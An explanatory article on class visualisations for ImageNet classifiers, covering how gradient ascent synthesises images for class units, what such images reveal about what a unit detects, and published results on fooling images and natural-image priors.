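# Class visualisations in ImageNet networks: how far synthetic images show what a class unit detects

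## Class units and how an image is made for one

A class visualisation is a synthetic image made to raise one output of an image classifier as high as possible. Each output stands for one category, such as dumbbell or dalmatian. In the simplest form of the method, a computer starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until that output is high, without using any photograph of the category. Since 2013 researchers have computed such images for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and people can often recognise parts of the named object in them. Whether these parts show what the network uses to identify the object depends on what the output computes and how the image is made.

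### The photographs and their labels

ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A model "trained on ImageNet" has usually learned from a much smaller set, the 2012 data of an annual competition that drew on the collection (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). That set has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and each photograph has one label. Researchers use another 50,000 photographs, 50 per class, to check a network on images it wasn't trained on.

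To fill a class, the organisers sent its names to image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid online workers to confirm that each photograph contained the object. They encouraged workers to accept photographs even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. The labels record only that the object is present, and they are very reliable. A manual check of 1,500 test images found 5 errors. The average object takes up 35.8% of the image area, which leaves a lot of room for companion objects (things that often appear with a class without being part of it, such as an arm holding a dumbbell), and the label does not mark which pixels belong to the dumbbell. The organisers knew that an algorithm could rely on context. In 2011 they added a separate task that required algorithms to locate the object as well as name it, to test whether algorithms had learned what the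 object itself looks like.

The list of classes is somewhat arbitrary. Russakovsky and colleagues report that they drew categories at random in the first year, filtered out obscure ones by hand, and later replaced some. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes, as are dumbbell and barbell. No class contains another, but two classes may look nearly alike.

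### From pixels to a class score

A network receives an image as an array of numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across this array. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. It then sets negative results to zero (rectification), and at some stages keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max-pooling). The next layer applies its own filters to these results, and later layers cover larger areas of the image. This design makes use of the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be related. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that a network that instead connects every input to every unit would perform about equally well if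 the pixels of all images were shuffled in the same way.

The network in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the work that first produced class visualisations for ImageNet, has five convolutional layers. Its last hidden layer has 4,096 units, where "hidden" means any unit before the output, and its output layer has 1,000 class units, one per category. Write h(I) for the list of 4,096 numbers that the last hidden layer gives for an image I. The class unit for category c computes

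S_c(I) = w_c · h(I) + b_c

where w_c is a list of 4,096 weights belonging to that class and b_c is a single constant. S_c(I) is the class score, also called the logit. This is ordinary linear classification. The lecture course Stanford CS231n (2025) introduces the same formula with raw pixels in place of h(I): the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, a table of weights, and ten scores. All 1,000 class units share the same h(I) and differ only in their weights and constants. After rectification no entry of h(I) is negative, so a hidden unit with a positive weight can only add to the score and one with a negative weight can only subtract from it.

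A last operation, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into class probabilities that add up to one:

P_c(I) = exp S_c(I) / Σ_j exp S_j(I)

The probability of a class therefore depends on every score. Take two classes that both score 4, so that each has a probability of 0.5. If the second score drops to 1, the probability of the first rises to 0.95 although its own score has not moved. For any two classes a and b, the ratio P_a/P_b equals exp(S_a − S_b), and the difference between the scores is

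S_a − S_b = (w_a − w_b) · h(I) + (b_a − b_b)

Training adjusts all the weights so that the labelled class of each photograph gets a higher probability. Adding the same amount to all 1,000 scores would leave every probability unchanged, so training depends only on the differences between scores. This is a slight problem for a method that maximises one score on its own.

### Gradient ascent on the image

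Activation maximisation was developed before it was used on ImageNet networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, where they wanted to find out what individual hidden units compute. Collecting the existing images that excite a unit most requires deciding how many to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each image matters. Erhan and colleagues instead used optimisation to search for an image that maximises the unit's activation, without limiting the search to existing images. The same method can be applied to a class unit.

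1. Choose a class c and freeze all the weights of the trained network.
2. Fill an image I with starting values, for example random noise.
3. Run the network forward on I and read off S_c(I).
4. Run back-propagation, the routine that computes weight changes during training, to obtain the gradient ∂S_c/∂I. It has one number for each colour value of each pixel: the rate at which the score rises as that value rises.
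5. Move the image a small step in that direction: I ← I + η ∂S_c/∂I, where η is the step size.
6. Bring the image back within a chosen limit. Erhan and colleagues rescaled it so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average in their dataset.
7. Return to step 3, and stop when the score barely rises or after a set number of rounds.

The linear case shows why the method needs a limit on the norm and repeated steps. If a unit computed w · I + b directly from the pixels, its gradient would be w for every image. Among images of norm ρ, the one with the highest score would be ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's weights displayed as a picture. Without a limit on the norm, there would be no best image, because raising the contrast of this one would always raise the score. In a deep network the gradient is J(I)ᵀw_c, where the table J(I) holds the derivative of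 each entry of h(I) with respect to each pixel value. J changes with the image, because the image determines which rectified values are zero and which values the pooling selects. The gradient therefore has to be recomputed after each step, and the climb may end on a local peak, which can differ with the starting image.

Erhan and colleagues ran gradient ascent from nine random starts on two kinds of network, a deep belief network and a stacked denoising auto-encoder, using 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they fed each unit's pattern back into the network, it mostly excited that unit and not the others. With 20 × 20 patches, however, the ascent no longer settled on a single pattern. They suggested that larger images might not permit such simple summaries, though they hoped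 that convolutional networks would help. A 224 × 224 image has about 125 times as many pixels as a 20 × 20 patch. There is therefore early evidence that one image can stand for one unit, but it comes from very small images, and the reported digit results come from networks trained without labels.

Simonyan and colleagues extended the procedure to the class units of an ImageNet network, with dumbbell, dalmatian and husky among their examples. The method has changed little since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same update rule, and *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a noise image of 128 × 128 pixels to inspect a network that counts bacterial colonies. The term "activation maximisation" now covers both uses. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated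 Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) defines it as the synthesis of inputs that strongly excite individual neurons or output classes.

### What "detects" can mean for a class unit

The category of a class unit is known in advance, whereas a hidden unit has no label, so a synthetic image may be the first clue to its role. Simonyan and colleagues draw this contrast with earlier work on a network trained without labels, in which researchers needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron for a given class. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses final-layer units as test cases with a known correct answer to compare ways of scoring explanations.

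The list of classes already gives the dumbbell unit's purpose, so a dumbbell shape in its visualisation does not reveal that purpose. Having a purpose does not guarantee performance, since the 2013 network gave its highest score to the wrong class for 39.7% of the validation photographs. The label also does not specify which visible features raise the score. These could be the handle, the round weights, the sheen of metal, the gym floor or the arm, because training rewards any feature that helps to separate photographs of dumbbells from photographs of the other 999 classes.

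The claim that the unit "detects" one of these features is ambiguous. It can mean that the feature belongs to the image with the highest score S_c among all possible arrays of pixels within the chosen limit. Gradient ascent searches for this image, though a local search may not find it, and no camera could produce most of the arrays in the search space.

It can also mean that the feature raises the score in photographs. A photograph with the feature then scores higher than an otherwise similar photograph without it. The difference between this and the maximising sense has a convenient mathematical expression in Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the distribution p(x) of natural images and describe the effect of a score s(x) by the tilted distribution

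q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

where β ≥ 0 sets how strongly high scores count and Z(β) makes the total equal one. An image with p(x) = 0 has q(x) = 0, however high its score. Activation maximisation, by contrast, seeks a single peak, and in their account that peak can lie away from natural images. The usual alternative, collecting the photographs that score highest, avoids this danger but depends on which photographs a finite dataset happens to contain. Their own experiments concern features inside a vision model called DINOv3 and not ImageNet class units, though the formula applies to any score.

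Finally, "detects" can mean that the feature distinguishes the class from its rivals. Suppose thick grey-and-white fur adds 5 to both the Siberian husky score and the Eskimo dog score. The fur raises the husky score in photographs and may well appear in the husky visualisation, but it leaves the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged. To distinguish class a from class b, a feature has to change the difference between their scores, S_a − S_b. An arm might likewise raise the dumbbell and barbell scores equally, while still separating both classes from dalmatian. This sense is the closest to what training rewards, and probably also to what most people mean by a detector.

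### From the image to the unit

Someone who looks at a class visualisation, recognises a pattern in it and concludes that the unit detects that pattern is making an inference in four steps:

1. The image scores high because of the pattern that the person recognises in it.
2. That pattern stands for what excites the unit in general.
3. The same pattern raises the score in photographs.
4. A person can use the pattern to predict the unit's response.

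There is a serious argument for step 1. Features occur together in photographs, so a high-scoring photograph of a dumbbell does not show whether the weights or the hand raised the score. An optimised image contains only what the ascent put there. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide to the method, therefore credits optimisation with separating the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. But the ascent also puts in whatever a person overlooks or takes for noise, so the argument supports step 1 only if the recognisable part of the image accounts for the score.

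The reasoning behind step 2 dates from 2009, when Erhan and colleagues proposed that a pattern with maximal response could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". The "could" matters because a unit may have several peaks of similar height, and the image shows one of them. Step 3 moves from the maximising sense of "detects" to the photographic one. Gradient ascent does not guarantee that move, so it needs measurements on photographs.

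Step 4 requires still more, because a prediction has to cover the inputs that don't activate the unit as well as those that do. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that is active only for pets responds to three of them. All three show animals, so the probability of the concept "animal" given that the unit is active is 1. The probability that the unit is active given the concept is only 0.5, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are animals too. Somebody who had seen only images that activate the unit would have no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", and so might wrongly predict a response to the flamingo.

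## What the 2013 method maximises: the class score, not the probability

The inference from a class visualisation to its unit starts with an image that makes the class score high. Simonyan and colleagues looked for this image by maximising

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

over all images I. The second term is a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. It replaces the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. A larger λ gives a fainter picture. The 2013 paper states no value for λ, no step size and no number of steps, so a reader can't reproduce the images exactly.

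The ascent starts from an image of zeros. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training photograph from each photograph before training the network, so an image of zeros represents that average. They added the average back to the finished image. The penalty measures how far an image departs from the average photograph, so a pixel that hardly affects the class score stays close to its average colour.

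### The network and the claims for its images

All the images come from one network, whose five convolutional layers have 64, 256, 256, 256 and 256 filters. The design follows the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 competition, but with fewer filters. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on the 1.2 million photographs of the 2013 competition, blanking out random parts of the photographs during training. The error of 39.7% given earlier is its top-1 error. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the five highest scores, is 17.7%. A single network of the 2012 design had a top-1 error of 40.7% and a top-5 error of 18.2%.

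The authors belonged to Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, which gave its initials to the networks VGG-16 and VGG-19. Those deeper networks date from 2014, so the 2013 images do not come from them.

Simonyan and colleagues call an image "representative of the class in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model". This is close to a description of the method, since the ascent searches for a high-scoring image. They also make a much stronger claim about what the network has learned, that the images depict "the notion of a class, memorised by a ConvNet". They point out that a single image shows different aspects of a class's appearance. That is easier to accept for a dalmatian than for a grocery store, which may appear in photographs as a shopfront or as shelves of fruit.

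The paper supports these claims by printing the images. It doesn't report the scores they reached, whether the network assigned them to the right class, or whether people could name them without the label. The paper tests only its other technique, a map of the pixels that most affect a class score in a given photograph. Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 competition, with a top-5 error of 46.4%.

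### When the score is linear in the pixels

There is one case in which a class visualisation can be worked out by hand. Suppose that

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

where w_c now has one weight for each pixel value, not one for each hidden unit. The gradient of the score minus the penalty is w_c − 2λI. It is zero at

I* = w_c / (2λ)

and the penalty ensures that this is the only maximum. As with a fixed norm, the best image is the unit's weights displayed as a picture, or its template. The constant b_c drops out because it has no effect on the gradient. The value of λ changes only the contrast.

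The starting image makes no difference to the result either. From an image of zeros, the first step gives ηw_c, which is already the template at low contrast, and after n steps the image is

[1 − (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ] w_c / (2λ)

If the ascent began with noise instead, each step would multiply the noise by 1 − 2ηλ, so with a small step size the noise would fade.

The linear case is also the most favourable one for the claim that one image can stand for a unit. Since w_c equals 2λI*, the score of any photograph I is

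S_c(I) = 2λ I* · I + b_c

Someone who had the visualisation, λ and one constant could calculate the unit's response to every possible image.

In a deep network, the gradient at a smooth peak must still balance the penalty, so the finished image satisfies I* = (1/2λ) ∂S_c/∂I, with the gradient taken at I*. A network built from rectification and max-pooling is linear within each region of images that activate the same hidden units and select the same values for pooling. The class visualisation is then the template for the region where the ascent ended, and photographs may lie in other regions with other templates. The constants in the hidden layers also matter because they help determine the boundaries between regions, so only the final b_c still drops out.

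### Two pixels and two dogs

Even in the linear case, the classifier may not label the image with the highest penalised dalmatian score as a dalmatian. Suppose a classifier has two pixels and two classes, dalmatian and a rival dog. The dalmatian weights are (3, 1), the rival's weights are (4, −1), and there are no constants. Pixel values can be negative because zero stands for the average. With λ = 1/2, the factor 2λ equals 1, so each class visualisation is identical to its weights. The dalmatian visualisation (3, 1) therefore scores 10 for dalmatian and 11 for the rival, and the classifier labels it as the rival.

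| Image | Dalmatian score | Rival score | Dalmatian probability | Dalmatian score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the starting image | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (3, 1), the dalmatian visualisation | 10 | 11 | 0.27 | 5 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | −6 | 0.99 | −3.5 |

The dalmatian visualisation, (3, 1), scores 10 for dalmatian but 11 for the rival, so the classifier labels it as the other dog. The classifier gives the image (−1, 2) a dalmatian probability close to 1, although its dalmatian score is lower than that of the blank starting image. The ascent would produce this second image if it maximised the dalmatian's lead over the rival instead of the dalmatian score, because the image is the difference between the two sets of weights, (3, 1) − (4, −1).

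Brightening the first pixel raises the dalmatian score by 3 for each unit of brightness, but it raises the rival's score by 4, so the classifier becomes less likely to answer "dalmatian". Only the second pixel favours the dalmatian over the rival. A person who looked at (3, 1) would probably miss this and conclude that a bright first pixel is the main sign of a dalmatian. In the terms used earlier, the dalmatian unit detects the first pixel both in the maximising sense and in the sense of raising the score in photographs, but that pixel doesn't distinguish the class from its rival.

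For a linear classifier without constants, a rival class b outscores class a on a's visualisation whenever w_a · w_b is greater than ‖w_a‖². This can only happen if b's weights have the larger norm, so a can't also outscore b on b's visualisation. In the dalmatian example, the rival's visualisation, (4, −1), scores 17 for the rival and 11 for the dalmatian.

### Why the authors chose the score

Simonyan and colleagues decided against maximising the class probability because an ascent can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. The image (−1, 2), for example, lowers the rival's score by 6 and the dalmatian's by 1 compared with the blank image, so the dalmatian's probability goes up. Such an image shows little about what excites the dalmatian unit, because it excites the unit less than a blank image does. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*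 (2025) gives the same reason for choosing the score.

Maximising the class score ignores the scores of the other classes. We can't tell from a high dalmatian score whether a feature is specific to dalmatians or common to dogs in general, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the network would assign the image to the class. To study how the network distinguishes a dalmatian from another breed, it would be better to maximise the difference between the two classes' scores.

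The 2013 paper also reports maximising the probability. It says the results "were not visually prominent" and presents this as confirmation of its reasoning. But the penalty could also explain the faint images. A probability can't exceed 1, so an image whose penalty is greater than 1 must do worse than the blank image. The best image must therefore have ‖I‖² below 1/λ, whatever the network has learned. In the two-pixel example, maximising the probability minus the same penalty gives roughly (−0.20, 0.40), which has about a seventh of the contrast of (3, 1). The gradient of the probability also contains the probability as a factor. With 1,000 classes, this factor is likely to be near 0.001 at the start, while the penalty keeps its full weight. A smaller λ might have produced much stronger images, but the paper does not state whether one was tried. The argument for maximising the score still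 holds, but the faint images add little support for it.

The relation between the two quantities is exact:

S_c(I) = log P_c(I) + L(I), where L(I) = log Σ_j exp S_j(I)

L(I) has the same value for every class. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses it to turn a classifier into a model of how likely an image is, and describes it as a degree of freedom that ordinary classification leaves unused. Ascent on the class score can raise the score by increasing either log P_c or L. Between the blank image and (3, 1), log P_c falls from −0.69 to −1.31, while L rises from 0.69 to 11.31. The dalmatian score increases only because L, which both classes share, rises by more than log P_c falls.

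### Adding the same function to every score

The shared part leads to an objection that applies to every class visualisation made from scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Let g(I) be any function of the image, and replace each score S_j(I) by S_j(I) + g(I). The new network makes the same predictions as the old one for every image, but the gradient of each class score has changed by ∂g/∂I. They conclude that individual scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

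They make the argument for gradients, but it also applies to class visualisations, because the ascent follows those gradients. In the two-pixel example, let g(I) be −3 times the first pixel plus 3 times the second. Adding g(I) to both scores changes the dalmatian weights to (0, 4) and the rival's to (1, 2). The difference between them is still (−1, 2), so no prediction changes, but the dalmatian visualisation moves from (3, 1) to (0, 4). The two classifiers therefore agree about every image but have different dalmatian visualisations. Both classify (3, 1) as the rival and (0, 4) as a dalmatian, the latter with a probability above 0.999.

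A stronger shift can make all the class visualisations look like any picture T. This happens with g(I) = −K‖I − T‖² when K is very large.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG-19 with its ImageNet weights. They summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to each of the 1,000 class scores. They then ran Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark the regions of a photograph that matter for a class. Maps computed from the altered network's scores highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from its probabilities did not change. Further training would not repair the network, because the added amount does not affect the training error. Lerma and Lucas did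 not make class visualisations, but ascent on these scores would presumably fill the top-left corner of every class's image with whatever excites the units there.

### How large the shared part is in a trained network

Lerma and Lucas built their shift by hand. They think it conceivable that one could arise by accident, because the training error is the same with and without it. Whether this is likely depends on the final layer. The average of all the class scores is

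S̄(I) = w̄ · h(I) + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the weights and constants over the classes. If w̄ is zero, the average score is the same for every image, and no shared function of the image is left over.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives how this average changes during training. Adding the same number to one hidden unit's weights for all classes does not change any prediction, so the training error has no slope in that direction. Ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of these weights at its initial value. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The sum then decays exponentially towards zero, at a rate that doesn't depend on the photographs or the task. Kunin and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 with Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset, and the measured sums followed the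 predicted curves almost perfectly.

This makes the objection much weaker for networks trained in the usual way. The initial weights are normally random numbers centred on zero, and the average of 1,000 of them is typically about 1/32 the size of a single one. Training doesn't enlarge that average, and weight decay slowly shrinks it. For example, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, 100,000 updates reduce it to 37% of its starting value. The 2013 paper doesn't mention weight decay, but the shared part should be small even without it.

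Once the average weights are zero, the predictions determine the scores up to a constant:

S_c(I) = log P_c(I) − (1/1000) Σ_j log P_j(I) + constant

Two such networks with identical predictions have identical class visualisations for the same starting image, λ and steps. So the shift shows that predictions alone do not determine a class visualisation, though ordinary training constrains it considerably.

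The equation also shows that the class score is measured against the average of all 1,000 classes. Every class has equal weight in that average, however similar it is to the one being visualised. If a dog's muzzle adds 5 to the scores of all 120 breeds and nothing to the other classes, the average rises by 0.6 and each breed gains 4.4 relative to it. Maximising the dalmatian score then still favours a muzzle, although a muzzle doesn't help distinguish dalmatians from the other 119 breeds. Removing the shared part therefore doesn't solve the problem of the two dogs.

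Srinivas and Fleuret also found evidence that class visualisations depend on the details of training far more than accuracy does. They trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Three had an extra training term that changed how the scores vary around each photograph. The first term, score matching, treats each class score as a measure of how likely an image of that class is, and pulls its gradients towards those of the real photographs. The second does the opposite, and the third penalises large gradients. They then made images from each version by gradient ascent on the class scores, starting from random inputs, and passed the images to a separately trained classifier.

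| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Synthetic images assigned to the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With the opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The opposite of score matching lowers accuracy by about 3 points and the share of recognised images from 59.5% to 16.4%. The penalty on large gradients lowers accuracy by 1.4 points but raises the share to 80.1%. These networks make different predictions, so a common shift in their class scores can't be the only difference between them. Someone who judged them by their class visualisations would suppose that the network with 16.4% had learned its classes badly, but it classifies photographs more accurately than the one with 72.8%.

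Srinivas and Fleuret conclude more generally that if exp S_c(I) measures how likely an image of class c is, the 2013 method finds the peaks of this implied distribution, and its images may reveal little about how the network separates the classes. This conclusion seems too strong for networks whose average weights are close to zero, because their scores follow from their predictions. It is still a fair warning against treating a peak of the score as the network's criterion for the class.

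### How often a network assigns the image to its own class

The two-pixel classifier assigns the dalmatian visualisation to the wrong class. One can easily test whether this also happens in ImageNet networks by making a visualisation for each class and feeding it back into the network.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) did this in *VITAL* for all 1,000 classes, with three random starts each. ResNet50 gave the right class the highest score for 21.3% of the images made with the Fourier method, which adjusts an image's waves instead of its pixels. The figure was 29.4% for MACO, which adjusts only the positions of the waves and keeps their strengths at those of photographs. It was 99.9% for the paper's own method, VITAL, which makes the activations inside the network resemble those for 50 photographs of the class, and 100% for DeepInversion, an older method that also relies on statistics of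 such activations.

For most classes, then, ascent on the ResNet50 class score produced an image that ResNet50 itself assigns to another class. The result varies widely between networks, from 9.2% on DenseNet121 to 66.1% on ConvNeXt for MACO, and from 15.5% to 60.1% on the same two networks for the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues suggest that the images contain irrelevant features that mislead the network. One of their examples fits the two-dog explanation fairly well. ResNet50 gives a MACO image for Maltese dog a probability of 0.41 for silky terrier, another small long-haired breed. The next most probable class is coral reef, at 0.20, which is hard to explain as a close rival and looks more like a response to texture.

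VITAL generates images that resemble photographs of the class rather than maximising the class score, so its images tend to be classified correctly. Its 99.9% figure is therefore not evidence about which image scores highest.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MACO, reports far better results for the method. Six other ImageNet classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNetV2 to the right class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. Images made from two transformer networks, FlexiViT and ViT, did less well, but MACO still beat the Fourier method in every comparison, with 48% to 96% against 25% to 62%.

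Oddly, other networks recognise MACO images much more often than the network that produced them does. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | Görgün and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network that the images come from | ResNet50 | ResNetV2 |
| Network that classifies them | the same ResNet50 | six other classifiers |
| Images per method | 1,000 classes, three starts each | 500, one class each |
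| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 512 × 512 |
| Random changes during the ascent, MACO | noise and crops | noise and crops |
| Random changes during the ascent, Fourier method | noise and crops | ten kinds of change |
| Right class, MACO | 29.4% | 82% to 97% |
| Right class, Fourier method | 21.3% | 20% to 64% |

The choice of classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a network should do better on its own images than on another network's. Görgün and colleagues also tested the images with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. It named the right class for only 12.9% of their MACO images from ResNet50, against 69.1% of photographs. CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels and is a harsher test than the six classifiers, but so low a figure suggests that the two teams' MACO images were quite different.

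The crops may be part of the reason. At each step, MACO cuts out a random piece that covers on average a quarter of the image, enlarges it to the network's input size, and raises the score of that piece. The network normally receives the whole image only in the test, where every pattern appears smaller and together with its neighbours. Görgün and colleagues also made MACO images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and the share classified correctly fell to 2.1%, although they found these larger images easier for people to read. This fits the explanation, but neither paper tests it. Both papers rank their own method above the rival methods, which the authors ran themselves.

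Neither 29.4% nor 97% can count as MACO's success rate until someone repeats the comparison with the same network, image size and crops. Both papers find, under their different conditions, that the Fourier method's images often fail to reach the right class, so a high class score isn't enough to ensure that the network picks that class.

The images in these tests are also not the highest-scoring ones. Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT and recorded the images' class score. It was 5.1 with all parts in place, 8.2 without the crops, and 11.7 without the crops or the noise. For the Fourier method, removing the random changes raised the score from 3.2 to 12.4. Each time, the higher-scoring images were further from photographs of their class, as measured by the activations inside the network. The restrictions that make class visualisations look more natural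 thus reduce the score an ascent can reach by more than half.

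## Unrecognisable images and the constraints that make images recognisable

A search for a high class score can easily produce an image in which nobody would recognise the class. Most methods therefore add a prior, which steers the search towards natural-looking images. Step 1 of the inference assumes that the image scores high because of the pattern a person recognises in it. Whether this is true depends on what the search finds without a prior and how much of the final image comes from the prior rather than the network.

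### High scores without a recognisable object

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would assign to a class with very high probability. They had hoped the images would be recognisable. They used a copy of AlexNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) with a top-1 error of 42.6%.

Most of their searches imitate evolution and use no gradients. The program keeps one image per class, the best so far. In each round it picks one of these images at random, changes it at random and runs it through AlexNet. If the changed image has a higher probability for any class than the image kept for that class, it takes that image's place. Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image:

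- In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own three colour values, which start as random noise and change independently.
- In the indirect encoding, a small network computes the colour of each pixel from its position, and the program changes this small network. Its units apply functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so a single change can make the whole image symmetrical or repeat a shape many times.

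People had already used the indirect encoding on the website PicBreeder to breed pictures of recognisable objects, and AlexNet's first guess often fitted the breeder's name for the object. So this encoding can produce pictures that both people and the network recognise.

Evolution mostly produced unrecognisable images. After 5,000 generations the indirectly encoded images had a median probability of 88.11%, close to the 86.7% for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. But the authors judged that a person who had not been told the class name would not assign the images to their classes. The directly encoded images had a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. Gradient ascent worked best, reaching 99.99% for 20 example classes when it started from the average photograph plus faint noise. Its images were also mostly unrecognisable.

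These searches maximise the class probability, while a class visualisation usually maximises the class score. But a probability of 0.9999 also requires the class score S_c to be at least 16 above the average of the other 999 scores. At that probability, exp S_c is 9,999 times the sum of exp S_j over the other classes, so S_c exceeds the logarithm of that sum by 9.2. That logarithm is at least log 999, or 6.9, above the average of the other scores.

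Nguyen and colleagues think such images exist because training only requires the network to separate the classes. The network divides up the space of all images, and photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. The region for "starfish" may be far larger than the part of it that contains starfish photographs, and an image deep inside the region can have a starfish probability near 1 without resembling any of them. A model that also estimated how likely each image is could discount these images.

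Some of the images still contain features of their class, such as the blue of water and the orange of a starfish in the starfish image, or red stitching on white in the baseball image. A few, including the strawberry and the monarch butterfly, resemble their class. Other networks also respond to some of the same patterns. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same design twice from different random weights, each network assigned the intended label to about 64% of the images evolved on the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper design, the figure was 17% to 21%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

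Different runs for the same class produced different kinds of image, so many different images score highly for each class, and a recognisable picture is only one of them. If a class visualisation shows a complete starfish, something other than the score must have excluded the blue and orange patterns that would also have scored highly.

The network was hardest to fool on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the many dog and cat photographs may have made it less prone to overfitting, or that the search may have had trouble finding an image that scores high for one breed and low for all similar breeds. The second problem does not arise when the search maximises the class score, which does not depend on the scores for other breeds.

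The authors also tried to fix the problem by training a new network with 9,000 images from the evolutionary runs added as a 1,001st class. Evolution against this network reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. But the network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the new class, so it had probably learned the style of the encoding.

### Limits on contrast and fine detail

Plain gradient ascent tends to produce extreme pixel values, fine regular patterns, and copies of common motifs without any overall structure. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, counter these with an operation r after each gradient step:

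I ← r(I + η ∂S_c/∂I)

The weakest version is r(I) = (1 − θ)I, which shrinks every pixel value slightly. It has nearly the same effect as the 2013 method's L2 penalty, λ‖I‖². It adds only the information that photographs rarely depart far from their average. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank the values by 1% per step, the average probability fell from 99.99% to 98.6%, and the images became more recognisable.

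Blurring adds the information that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Its effect is easiest to see if one describes the image as a sum of waves. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies a wave that is ℓ pixels long by

exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²)

A Gaussian blur with σ equal to one pixel preserves about 98% of the amplitude of a 32-pixel wave, but only about 1% of that of a two-pixel wave. As *Feature Visualization* points out, blurring is equivalent to an L2 penalty that grows with frequency, and it weakens real edges as well as noise.

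Yosinski and colleagues also clip pixels, setting them to zero, which is the average colour. One version clips the pixels with the smallest values, and another clips those with the least effect on the unit. Nguyen and colleagues combine blur with clipping the weakest 20% of pixels. Clipping adds the assumption that an object need not fill the picture.

Yosinski and colleagues tried random settings to find good combinations of these operations. Choosing among the results can also introduce information about a class, because someone who keeps the settings that produce the most dumbbell-like images is relying on their own idea of a dumbbell.

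Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use a penalty called total variation, which is, up to scaling,

R(I) = Σ (d_x² + d_y²)^(β/2)

Here d_x and d_y are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, and the sum covers all pixels and colours. If brightness rises by 1 over one pixel, the penalty is 1 for any β. If the rise is spread evenly over ten pixels, the penalty is still 1 with β = 1, but only 0.1 with β = 2. The usual choice of β = 1 left isolated spikes in their images, so they set β to 2 and accepted some blur. They also kept every pixel value within twice its typical size. They scaled both terms using typical values for the brightness of pixels and the difference between neighbours.

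They argue for such priors on the grounds that people use networks on photographs, and that training leaves the behaviour on other images essentially "unspecified". This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how networks behave on photographs, but using the priors means giving up the search for the highest-scoring image overall.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) report in *Inceptionism* that gradient ascent from noise does not work very well on its own for producing an image of a banana, but it does work with a constraint, for example that neighbouring pixels must be correlated. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell images apart contains so much of the information needed to generate them.

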